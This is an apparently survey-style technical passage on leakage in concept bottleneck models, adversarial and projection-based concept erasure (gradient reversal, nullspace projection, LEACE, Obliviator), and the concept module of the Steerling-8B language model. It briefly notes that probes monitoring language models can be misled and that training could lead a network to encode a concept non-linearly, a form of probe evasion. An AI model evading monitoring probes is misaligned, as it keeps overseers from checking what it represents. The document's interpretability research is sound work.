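The effect doesn't depend on 4 and 5 being related to the task. Mahinpei and colleagues also invented concepts by splitting the space of images at random and labelling one side "yes" and the other "no". Using only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, they compared networks that received the true yes-or-no labels with networks that received the detectors' scores.

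| Number of random concepts | Odd-or-even accuracy from true yes-or-no values | Accuracy from detector scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network given the image itself reached 99% accuracy. With enough meaningless concepts, the scores preserved most of the information needed for the task. The middle column also shows that many yes-or-no values together carry a lot of information. High accuracy from a concept bottleneck is therefore weak evidence that the concepts explain the label.

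Another of their experiments left out a concept that the model needed. They generated three independent numbers and set the label to "yes" if at least two were positive. The model's only concepts were whether the first number was positive and whether the second was. If the two concepts agree, they determine the label, and if they disagree, the model has to guess. This gives an accuracy of 75% and an AUC of 0.875, which is what a network trained on the true concept values achieved. The jointly trained bottleneck model reached an AUC of 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a score with no information about that number would give 0.5.

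Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same kind of leakage on knee X-rays. They trained joint bottleneck models with one of the ten concepts each and compared them with predictors given that concept's true value. For the tenth concept, the grade error was 0.80 with the true value and 0.44 with the joint model's score. Across the ten single-concept models, the joint errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts, so a score named after one clinical sign carried almost all the information used for the diagnosis.

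Using the true values of all ten concepts gave an error of 0.16, far lower than that of any bottleneck model. The concepts therefore described the disease well, and the models' remaining errors came mainly from predicting the concepts imperfectly. With good enough concept detectors, the joint model could have predicted the disease accurately without leaking extra information through its concept values.

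Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that sequential and independent models perform about as well as the true concept and that their training does not encourage leakage. Their figures suggest a small difference between the two kinds of model. The sequential model's error was 0.02 to 0.09 lower than the true concept's for nine of the ten concepts, while the independent model's error was higher for some concepts and lower for others. This agrees with Mahinpei's finding that sequential training reduces leakage but does not prevent it.

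### Detectors that look at the wrong part of the bird

Even without leakage through f, a "wing" score may not come from the wing. Margeloiu and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to find which pixels affected each concept score. This method gradually changes a blank or noisy image into the photograph and adds up each pixel's influence on the score along the way. For "wing pattern", the influential pixels covered the entire bird. For "leg colour", the leg had little influence according to several methods of this kind. The independent models had the same problem as the joint ones, so the label loss can't be the only cause. Margeloiu and colleagues warn that these methods may not suit bottleneck models, and they show example images without measuring how often the problem occurs.

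Every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so a detector can recognise the species from any feature and then give that species' usual wing colour. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species-level labels with the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph and found they agreed in about 82% of cases. A detector that reported exactly what the crowdworker saw would therefore score about 82% on the usual test. Koh and colleagues' models scored 97%, which is possible only if their detectors also predict attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

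To estimate how well the concepts alone can identify a species, Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the crowdworkers' labels. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time. This is only a rough limit, because the labels contain mistakes and an image may show degrees of redness that a yes-or-no label leaves out. But it is less than half the accuracy of the joint bird model, so a large part of that model's accuracy must come from something other than the concepts.

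To find out where, they limited each concept score to one small patch of the image. In a standard network, a score can depend on almost the whole image. They then froze the concept scores and fitted a new probe to predict the species from them. The probe's accuracy was 72% with the standard network and 43% with small patches. The second figure is close to what the crowdworkers' labels support.

Even when restricted to small patches, the detectors for body, wing and tail concepts often used a patch of the head if the training labels were the same for the whole species. A bird's head can identify its species, and the species determines these labels. Restricting the detectors to small patches revealed this shortcut but didn't remove its cause, the species-level labels.

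Saralajew and colleagues also covered up the relevant part of the bird when testing a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. The model's concept scores barely changed. They cite similar results from earlier work, in which masking a region changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 points whether or not the region was relevant.

But a bottleneck can reduce one kind of reliance on the wrong pixels. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own type of scene in training, such as a forest path, and then shuffled the scenes for testing. The ordinary network's error was 62.7%, while the bottleneck models' errors were between 48.2% and 49.6%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so black wings appeared in front of many different scenes and the scene was less useful for predicting them.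 This doesn't apply to the head, which is always attached to the same species. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) reports a smaller benefit. Coloured backgrounds matched the species 80% of the time in training and 30% in testing, and accuracy was 27.7% for the ordinary network and 32.9% for the joint bottleneck.

### Measuring leakage

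Leakage that doesn't reduce accuracy won't show up in ordinary test results. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses two published measures. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the label than the concept's true value does, averaged over all concepts. In the invented example, if A and B are the only species and are equally common, the true value of "red wing" gives 0 bits about the species because it is the same for both. The score gives 1 bit, so the leakage is 1 bit before any rescaling. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other.

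In that paper, concept-task leakage was 0.052 for the ordinary bottleneck model, 0.098 for the concept embedding model, and 0.108 for a model that represents its uncertainty about each concept. A fourth design had a leakage of only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Low leakage is therefore reassuring only if the model's label prediction depends on its concept scores. Each model was trained only once, so the ranking of the concept embedding model and the uncertainty model could easily change.

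Other measures also compare predicted and true concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) adds concepts one at a time, from least to most correlated with the label. At each step it compares how well the predicted and the true values predict the label, then averages the gaps where the predicted values do better. Starting with the least relevant concepts makes leakage easy to see, for the same reason that Mahinpei's 4s and 5s did. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested an information-based measure on synthetic data where they could control the leakage. The measure behaved as expected there and in preliminary tests on jointly trained models, but the result depended on which classifier they used to estimate the information.

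The most direct evidence on the effect of joint training is the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, who varied the training and kept the rest of the design the same. They measured how well a new probe could identify the species from the frozen concept scores. After small patches had reduced this figure to 43%, adding the label loss raised it again, which means that joint training added information about the species to the scores. It also lowered concept accuracy. The calculation with species A and B would predict both changes.

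### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to give up joint training. Switching to independent training lowered species accuracy by 4.1 points in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, and by 1.2 points with VGG-16. Sequential training reduces accuracy about as much on birds and still leaks, although *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) reports that it makes concept detectors more robust to adversarial inputs.

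Another option is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the label layer, so that 0.70 and 0.80 both become 1. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou tried this with their own bottleneck model. Rounding during training reduced species accuracy from 83.6% to 82.1%, and rounding only at test time reduced it to 83.0%. On images of cancer tissue, accuracy fell from 53.4% to 52.6% and 52.8%, respectively. They took these small losses as a sign that the model did not depend on leakage.

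That conclusion is too strong for the birds. Each species has its own combination of 112 yes-or-no labels, so rounded scores can still identify the species without any evidence from the named parts, as Saralajew and colleagues point out. Rounding removes information carried by the size of a score, but the detector can still output "yes" for red wings based on the bird's head. Yes-or-no values can also carry unintended information when the concepts mean nothing, as Mahinpei's random concepts show.

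If the list of concepts is incomplete, the designer can add a side channel, a separate path for information the concepts don't cover. The shape of the tail could then reach the label layer without altering the "red wing" score. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez attribute leakage to having too few concepts for the task and a concept predictor that is not expressive enough. They address the first problem with a side channel that carries only yes-or-no values, and the second by predicting the concepts one after another, so that each prediction can take the earlier ones into account. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's comparison includes a model that appears to use this sequential approach. It identified 81.6% of birds, 1.5 points more than the joint bottleneck and 0.7 less than the ordinary network.

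A side channel doesn't guarantee that the unnamed information will go through it. In the experiment with three numbers, Mahinpei and colleagues added a free unit that could represent the missing third number. Its AUC for that number was 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs, so it sometimes learned the number and sometimes didn't. The "first number" and "second number" scores still carried information about the third. Koh and colleagues also object that if the channel carries information about wing colour too, correcting the wing-colour score changes only part of what the model uses.

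The concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers, called an embedding, that can also hold information beyond the concept. In Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's comparison, it identified 82.5% of birds, slightly more than the ordinary network. But the concepts it shows to the user did not explain its predictions. Saralajew and colleagues could not reconstruct the predictions from the displayed concept scores, because the missing information about the species was in the embeddings. Language models such as Steerling-8B may have the same problem, since no list of concepts is likely to cover everything needed to predict text.

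Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's own remedy adds two losses. Their cooperative model predicts the species twice, once from the concept scores and once directly from the layer that the concept detectors share. The second prediction plays no part in the final answer, but its loss trains the shared layer to keep information that is useful for the task. This is close to the extra classifiers of deep supervision. They combine it with a concept orthogonal loss:

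(1 − d₁) + μ|d₂|

Here d₁ is the similarity between the shared activations of two images that have the same value for a concept, d₂ is the similarity for two images with different values, and μ (λ in the paper) sets the balance. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss therefore pulls together the activations of images with the same value and pushes those of images with different values towards right angles.

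| Model on birds | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept accuracy with orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.3% | – | – |
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 93.2% | 96.4% |
| Concept embedding | 82.5% | 94.8% | 97.0% |
| Cooperative | 83.6% | 93.9% | 97.3% |

With the orthogonal loss, the cooperative model's species accuracy rose further, to 84.1%, and its concept accuracy also improved. Neither figure measures leakage, and the paper acknowledges that it used only accuracy to test for it. The cooperative model trains the layer below the concepts to recognise species, which gives the detectors an easy way to predict species-level labels without using the wing's appearance. The orthogonal loss is also limited by its form. If two birds share a wing colour but differ in beak shape, the loss pulls the same pair of activations together for wing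 colour and pushes them apart for beak shape. It can make the concepts easier to predict without giving each one its own direction.

Making concepts uncorrelated doesn't solve the problem either. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, which rotates and rescales a layer so that each concept has its own axis and the axes are uncorrelated. They could still predict any of three concepts about digits from any of the axes, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square.

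*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) targets the excess information more directly. Its "minimal" model predicts the concept from its representation, as usual, and also predicts the representation from the concept. If "red wing" is true for both species A and species B, the second predictor must give the same value for both. Any difference between their representations therefore increases the loss, so training favours representations that carry only the concept.

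Whether a designer should remove all leakage depends on how complete the concept list is. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues against treating all leakage as harmful, and Saralajew and colleagues agree that a model with an incomplete list may need some leakage to be accurate. In the invented example, a model with a strict bottleneck could only guess between species A and B. Adding "tail shape" to the list would solve that without leakage, but someone would have to notice that the concept was missing and label the photographs for it.

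## Removing a concept with an opposing probe

A concept loss usually trains a network to make a concept easy to decode, but researchers can also train the network to make a probe for the concept fail, for example so that a system for screening job applications doesn't encode the applicant's gender. The opposing probe usually fails by the end of training, but a new probe can often recover the concept from the same activations. Probes also tend to use features that merely correlate with the concept, so removing those features can hurt performance on the main task.

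### Gradient reversal

The standard method comes from work on a different problem. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted to train a classifier on labelled images of one kind, such as computer-generated ones, and use it on another kind, such as photographs, for which they had no labels. They tried to make the activations look alike for both kinds. Their network has an encoder that turns an image into activations, a label predictor that names the object from those activations, and a probe that predicts which kind of image it was. The objective is

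E = L_task − λ L_probe

where L_task is the label predictor's loss, L_probe is the probe's loss and λ sets the balance. The encoder and the label predictor minimise E, and the probe maximises it. Because of the minus sign, the probe maximises E by predicting as well as it can, while the encoder lowers E by making the probe's predictions worse. Training looks for a saddle point, where neither side can do better by changing only its own weights.

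Ganin and Lempitsky implemented this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the probe. The layer leaves activations unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. This lets ordinary training software update all three parts at once.

In the earlier worked example, h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and the probe's probability is 82%. If the concept is present, the gradient of the probe's loss with respect to h is (0.82 − 1)w, or about (−0.27, −0.09). An ordinary concept loss with a step of size 1 would add (0.27, 0.09) to h and raise the probability. With the gradient reversed and λ = 1, h moves to (1.73, −1.09), and the probability falls to 74%.

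If the probe stayed frozen, the encoder could keep changing the activations until the probe's predictions were reliably wrong, and a new probe could recover the concept by reversing them. An opposing probe that keeps training would learn this reversal. Ideally, training ends when the activations have the same distribution with and without the concept, so that no probe can do better than guessing. But the encoder trains against only one probe, which can fail to detect the concept when other probes would succeed.

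### Recovering race, gender and age from tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how much an opposing probe removes. Their encoder was a small recurrent network that read a tweet and produced a list of activations. The two main tasks were to predict whether the tweet had contained positive or negative emojis and whether it had mentioned another user. They deleted the emojis and mentions beforehand. The attributes to remove were the writer's race, gender and age group (18–34 or 35 and over). They used African-American English and Standard American English as proxies for race, so the race label was closely tied to the wording.

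They trained on about 160,000 tweets per dataset and balanced the data so that guessing an attribute would be right 50% of the time, even given the main label. During training, the opposing probe's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture on the same tweets.

| Main task | Attribute | Retrained probe, no opposing probe in training | Retrained probe, with opposing probe | Main-task accuracy, without and with |
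|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

In the network trained to predict sentiment, the opposing probe predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, while the retrained probe reached 56.0% on the same encoder. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the retrained probe reached 59.7%. The method removed more than half of the race signal in the sentiment network but only a small part of the gender and age signals. Because the data were balanced, a correlation between the main label and the attribute can't explain the remaining signal.

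Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoder had not fully removed the concept even from its representations of the training tweets. New probes fitted to 90% of those tweets reached 58% to 64% accuracy on the other 10%.

They also tried stronger opposition. Using five opposing probes at once lowered recovery accuracy in the sentiment network from 56.0% to 54.8% for race and from 58.5% to 54.1% for gender. With ten, the network failed to learn the main task. Raising λ to 5 reduced sentiment accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing. Periodically resetting the opposing probe to random weights did not help. No setting removed an attribute completely, and none worked best for every task.

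In a second dataset, race and sentiment were correlated. A new probe recovered race with 73.5% accuracy when the model was trained without an opposing probe, and 60.6% when it was trained with one. Larger opposing probes were less effective, leaving accuracy at 64% to 69%. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested the new probes on balanced data so that the probes couldn't score well by guessing race from sentiment.

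### Why a probe uses more than its concept

If a main-task feature helps predict the concept, a probe will use it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use such a feature even when the concept's own features already give 100% accuracy.

Their proof assumes conditions that should favour a clean probe. The activations separate neatly into concept features, which change when the concept in the input changes, and main-task features, which don't. The concept features alone classify every training example correctly. The probe is linear and has the largest possible margin (the distance from its boundary to the nearest example). When the classes are separable, and under mild conditions, a linear probe trained for long enough with the usual logistic loss approaches this solution.

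If the main-task features can also separate the concept on the few examples nearest to the best clean probe's boundary, tilting the boundary slightly towards those features moves all of these examples further from it. Other examples may move closer, but they start far enough away that a slight tilt still increases the margin. Training therefore selects the tilted probe over the clean one.

In an invented example, each biography has two numbers, m, which is positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and g, which is positive for men and negative for women. Half the biographies are of men, 80% of the men are surgeons, and 80% of the women are nurses. The text signals gender more strongly for male nurses and female surgeons than for male surgeons and female nurses.

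| Biography | Share | (m, g) | Distance from boundary, probe (0, 1) | Distance from boundary, probe (1, 1) | After removing the direction (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 40% | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| Female nurse | 40% | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | 10% | (−1, 3) | 3 | 1.41 | (−2, 2) |
| Female surgeon | 10% | (1, −3) | 3 | 1.41 | (2, −2) |

The clean gender probe has weights (0, 1) and ignores profession. It is always right and has a margin of 1. The probe with weights (1, 1) is also always right, but its margin is 1.41, the largest possible. Its average cross-entropy loss is also lower when both weight vectors have length 1, at 0.22 compared with 0.26 for the clean probe. Training therefore produces a gender probe that gives profession as much weight as gender. Probes that monitor language models can go wrong in the same way.

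### How removal damages the main task

One way to remove a concept after training is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. They fit a linear probe, delete its direction from the representations as in amnesic probing, fit another probe to what is left, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing.

The last column of the table shows the first round. Before the deletion, a profession classifier that used only the sign of m was always right. Afterward, 80% of the biographies are at (0, 0), where the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy falls to 60%. The concept is still present in the other 20%, because male nurses and female surgeons are at opposite ends of a line. A second round removes that line and leaves every biography at (0, 0).

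The deletion also turns a fair classifier into an unfair one. After the first round, the first number is (m − g)/2, which depends on gender. Suppose a new biography of a male surgeon signals his gender strongly and has activations (1, 3). The deletion changes them to (−1, 1), and the classifier now classifies him as a nurse. Kumar and colleagues proved that later rounds can't undo this mixing. They also proved that each round in a new direction shrinks the activations, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in them.

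An ideal removal would delete g and keep m. The profession classifier would still be right every time, and a retrained probe could use profession to guess gender correctly for 80% of people. After the first round of projection, a retrained linear probe is right for only 60%, so judging by probe accuracy would make the faulty removal look better than the ideal one.

Adversarial training has a similar flaw. Suppose each person is described by a profession feature m and a gender feature g, with equal numbers of male surgeons at (1, 1), female surgeons at (3, −1), female nurses at (−1, −1) and male nurses at (−3, 1). The encoder passes on a single number. If that number is m, the profession margin is 1, and a gender probe with its threshold at zero is 50% accurate. If it is (m + g)/√2, every surgeon gets 1.41 and every nurse gets −1.41. The probe is still 50% accurate, but the profession margin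 is larger, so training favours this encoder even though it uses gender. Changing g from 1 to −1 for a male surgeon would lower the output from 1.41 to 0, and the classifier could no longer decide between the professions. Kumar and colleagues proved that such an encoder exists whenever the concept and the main label are related in a suitable way on the examples nearest the main-task boundary. Under further conditions, it also has a lower combined adversarial loss than an encoder that uses only the main-task feature.

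### Experiments on classifiers that ignored the concept

These proofs assume a fixed encoder and neatly separated features, so Kumar and colleagues ran experiments without those assumptions, mostly using the language model RoBERTa.

| Main task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|
| Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "never" |
| Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
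| Is a tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race |
| Does a synthetic text contain a number word? | Length of the text |

They varied how often the main label and the concept label agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards. To get a classifier that didn't use the concept, they trained it only on examples with one value of the concept. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged.

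With nullspace projection, main-task accuracy on the synthetic texts eventually fell to 50% at every level of correlation, and faster when the correlation was higher. On the contradiction task, accuracy eventually fell to chance at every level except 50% agreement. On the two tweet tasks, it fell below 60%. *Null It Out* reports the same pattern. When race and sentiment were uncorrelated, projection lowered sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75%, but when 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. Losing race as a clue could explain a fall only to about 76%, so the rest of the drop probably comes from damage to other features.

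Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues tested the classifier from the round when main-task accuracy first dropped, using the synthetic texts with 80% agreement. Changing a text's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before removal began.

These results also weaken amnesic probing as a test of whether a network uses a concept, because removing the concept lowered performance even in classifiers that had never used it.

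To test adversarial removal, they compared accuracy on minority examples, where the usual correlation between concept and label is reversed, with that of a clean classifier. Their spuriousness score is

|1 − (classifier's minority accuracy) / (clean classifier's minority accuracy)|

If a clean classifier gets 80% of the minority examples right and the tested one gets 60%, the score is 0.25. On the contradiction task, adversarial training lowered the score below that of ordinary training but left it well above zero. It made no significant difference on the tweets. On the synthetic texts, it produced a nonzero score, whereas ordinary training scored zero. A clean contradiction classifier given adversarial training had a low score for the first six iterations, but the score then rose, so the training had taught the classifier to use the concept the method was meant to remove.

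On the contradiction task, the opposing probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the rate at which the two labels agree. We would expect the same accuracy after a perfect removal, since the main-task features would still predict the concept that often. But the spuriousness scores show that the removal was incomplete, so we can't tell from this probe accuracy whether a removal succeeded.

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any removal method based on a probe will have similar problems. They suggest either training on pairs of texts that differ only in the concept or constraining the classifier's predictions instead of its activations. The first option works only if someone can write good pairs.

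### What LEACE guarantees

Nullspace projection often needs many rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 probes for biographies encoded with the language model BERT. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection based on the difference between the groups' average activations protects about as well against linear probes and changes the rest of the space less.

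*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activation. This holds for cross-entropy and any other convex loss. With a convex loss, a predictor's average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. For a linear predictor, that average score is the score at the group's average activation. If all groups share the same average activation, giving every example that score does at least as well as the predictor does.

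LEACE equalises the averages with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. For a concept with two values, its formula reduces to

r(h) = h − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − h̄) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d

where d is the difference between the two group averages, h̄ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. In the invented biographies, the average for men is (0.6, 1.4) and the average for women is (−0.6, −1.4), so d = (1.2, 2.8). The factor in brackets works out as (m + g)/4. Like the tilted probe, LEACE measures m + g, but it subtracts along d instead of along (1, 1).

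| Biography | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (1, 1) | (0.4, −0.4) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0.4) |
| Male nurse | (−1, 3) | (−1.6, 1.6) |
| Female surgeon | (1, −3) | (1.6, −1.6) |

Men and women now both average (0, 0), and the profession classifier is still right for all four groups. On real biographies encoded with BERT, LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear probes for gender to chance and lowered profession accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When *LEACE* compared methods for removing parts of speech from BERT, 20 rounds of nullspace projection deleted 360 dimensions without fully removing the concept, while LEACE deleted 17.

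The guarantee covers only the expected loss of linear probes, not their accuracy or ranking. In the example, a non-linear probe can identify every man by checking whether the first number is either 0.4 or −1.6. Even a linear score still carries some information about gender. A threshold at zero gets gender right for 80% of people, and the AUC is 0.64. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can be informative as measured by AUC even when the averages are equal.

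The same paper notes that the guarantee applies to the dataset as a whole, not within each class of the main task. Among the surgeons in the example, men are at 0.4 and women at 1.6, so a linear probe can separate them perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this and fitted each probe within a single, randomly chosen profession.

LEACE doesn't prevent features from mixing either. The first number is now 0.7m − 0.3g, which is −0.2 for the surgeon at (1, 3), so the classifier still labels him a nurse.

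How much a non-linear probe can recover depends on the probe. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word embeddings, the accuracy of a linear probe fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, but a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also non-linear, did no better than chance. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every non-linear probe without destroying other information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, activations could hold a concept in a form as hard to decode as encrypted text.

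The paper also suggests applying LEACE at every layer during training, so that a network learns to work without the concept. But gradient descent might lead the network to encode the concept in an entirely non-linear way, which would be a form of probe evasion.

### Removal against non-linear probes

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the non-linear problem as largely unsolved. Its method learns a projection that gives the groups similar distributions, not just similar averages.

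*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested earlier concept-erasure methods, including nullspace projection and an adversarial method that fine-tunes the language model. It used several non-linear probes and reported the highest accuracy that any probe reached. On three datasets encoded with fine-tuned BERT, a probe could still predict gender or race with accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best of these methods.

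Obliviator replaces the opposing probe with a direct measure of dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. The criterion adds up the relationships that smooth functions of the activations and the concept can detect, and with a suitable choice of functions it is zero only if the two are independent. Obliviator reduces this dependence in stages while preserving information about the main task, and it lowered the accuracy of non-linear probes to about chance. Because the criterion is estimated from a finite sample, this result is strong evidence about the probes tested but doesn't guarantee that all others would fail.

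Removing the concept reduced performance on the main task less for activations from Llama and DeepSeek models than for those from BERT, which Akbari and colleagues attribute to the newer models separating gender from profession more cleanly. The reduction was larger when the data were skewed so that race and sentiment were correlated. *MANCE* (2026) is meant to limit such damage by keeping the edited activations close to those the network naturally produces, and it can be added to any existing removal method.

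*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives conditions for removing a concept completely. An encoder maps the original activations to a new representation, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the activations from that representation and the concept's true value. Training penalises both reconstruction error and dependence between the representation and the concept. If reconstruction is perfect and the representation is fully independent of the concept, no probe can recover the concept from the representation, and all the other information in the activations is preserved. In practice, training meets these conditions only approximately.

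The proof also assumes that all the information worth keeping starts out independent of the concept. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that this is idealised, and in their simulations small departures from the assumption did only a little harm. If that information is strongly correlated with the concept, no method can keep all of it while removing the concept. In the invented biographies, 80% of men and 20% of women are surgeons, so a profession prediction that is fully independent of gender can be right at most 70% of the time.

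## Concept labels in the pretraining of Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B is an eight-billion-parameter language model that the company Guide Labs trained from the start to detect 33,732 named concepts. Each of its output scores is exactly the sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. On benchmarks it beats two of six open models of similar size and trails the other four, all of which used at least about twice as much training compute. Guide Labs reports that named and unnamed concepts separate more cleanly as models grow, but its measurements don't show how much of a prediction comes from the named ones.

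### Atlas, the labelling system

To train concept detectors together with a language model, Guide Labs needed concept labels for its whole training corpus. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system called Atlas was used to produce them.

Steerling-8B's developers first cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most of them about 150 tokens long. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, gave each chunk 10 to 15 short tags describing features such as its topic, purpose and tone. Part of a web page about the Pokémon cartoon got tags including "anime", "storytelling" and "lighthearted". This produced about 14 million distinct tags.

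The researchers grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters and dropped about 17,000 whose tags didn't fit together. They used Mistral to name and describe the remaining clusters, then merged near-duplicates. Adding short fixed lists for tone, demographic references and alignment-related content brought the total to 33,732 concepts. They then trained a smaller model on 2.3 million chunks to predict the concepts, and used it to label 11 billion chunks containing 1.5 trillion tokens. Each label applies to a whole chunk and doesn't identify the words that express the concept.

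Mistral also rated the labels on a scale where 1 means absent from the chunk, 2 tangential, 3 moderately connected and 5 central. The original tags averaged 3.6 and the concepts derived from them 3.5, but the smaller model's labels, which Steerling trained on, averaged 2.9. People who rated tags and concepts in samples of 50 chunks scored them about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did.

### The human check of the concepts

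A language model can give a convincing name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested whether people would recognise the concepts. For 100 concepts from different subject areas, they listed the words that were most over-represented in each concept's chunks, as measured by

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

If "goalkeeper" makes up one in 1,000 words in chunks about football and one in 100,000 words overall, its lift is 100.

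In the first phase, nine annotators saw only these word lists. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. In the 303 responses, 55% of the ratings were 4 or 5, 27% were 3, and 17% were 1 or 2.

In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from other concepts averaged 2.72 if they had a similar meaning and 2.08 if they came from a neighbouring subject category.

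The names therefore seem to describe the word lists well, at least in the small sample tested. But the annotators never saw the chunks, so the study didn't measure how often a chunk labelled "football" is about football. The evidence on that is Mistral's average rating of 2.9.

### The concept module

Steerling is a diffusion language model. During training, it learns to predict hidden tokens from the rest of the text. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens and fills in one at a time, beginning with the one it predicts most confidently.

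The concept module sits between the last layer and the output layer, so it can't deprive later layers of information in the way that an early classifier can. It receives h, a list of 4,096 activations for each token, and writes it as a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + r

Each named concept has a detector that outputs a score between 0 and 1, and an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that training also adjusts. To compute the known part k, the module multiplies each embedding by its concept's score and adds up the results. It computes the unknown part u the same way from 101,196 concepts that have no names or labels. The residual r is what is left over, h − k − u.

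The output layer scores each possible token with a weighted sum, v · h, where v contains the weights for that token. Because h = k + u + r, the score splits exactly into v · k + v · u + v · r. In an invented example with two activations, h = (3, 2) and the token "goal" has weights v = (2, 1), so its score is 8. The football detector outputs 0.8 and the football embedding is (1, 0), which gives k = (0.8, 0). If u = (1.7, 1.9), then r = (0.5, 0.1), and the score of 8 is made up of 1.6 from football, 5.3 from unnamed concepts and 1.1 from the residual.

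Because r makes up any difference, the three parts always add up to exactly the original h, as Madsen and colleagues note in one of their ablations (experiments that change one part of the design). Deleting the module from the finished model would therefore not change its predictions. One could also split any other language model's activations this way, using random embeddings, and the parts would still add up exactly.

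In Steerling, information can pass through the residual and through unnamed concepts as well as named ones. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the module as one that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", which fits the original bottleneck models better than it fits Steerling.

Removing the residual would close one of these paths, but in a trial with a 1.5-billion-weight model, it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, from about 36% to 31%. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. Guide Labs kept the residual and calls it a "small correction term" in the documentation of its released software.

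Two training techniques give the named concepts a role in predictions. The first randomly drops some of the residual, 10% in pretraining and 30% later, so that the output layer can't depend on it entirely. The second, teacher forcing, replaces k with k*, the sum of the embeddings of the concepts that Atlas assigned to the chunk. If "football" is among the labels, its embedding helps to predict the hidden words, and training moves the embedding towards words such as "goal". Guide Labs used teacher forcing for every prediction at first and gradually reduced this to half of them.

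A second trial suggests that keeping some teacher forcing helps embeddings match their concepts. Mistral rated from 1 to 5 how well the tokens favoured by each embedding matched the concept's name. The average rating was about 3.7 when the rate of teacher forcing fell only to half, but 2.6 when it fell to zero.

### The four losses

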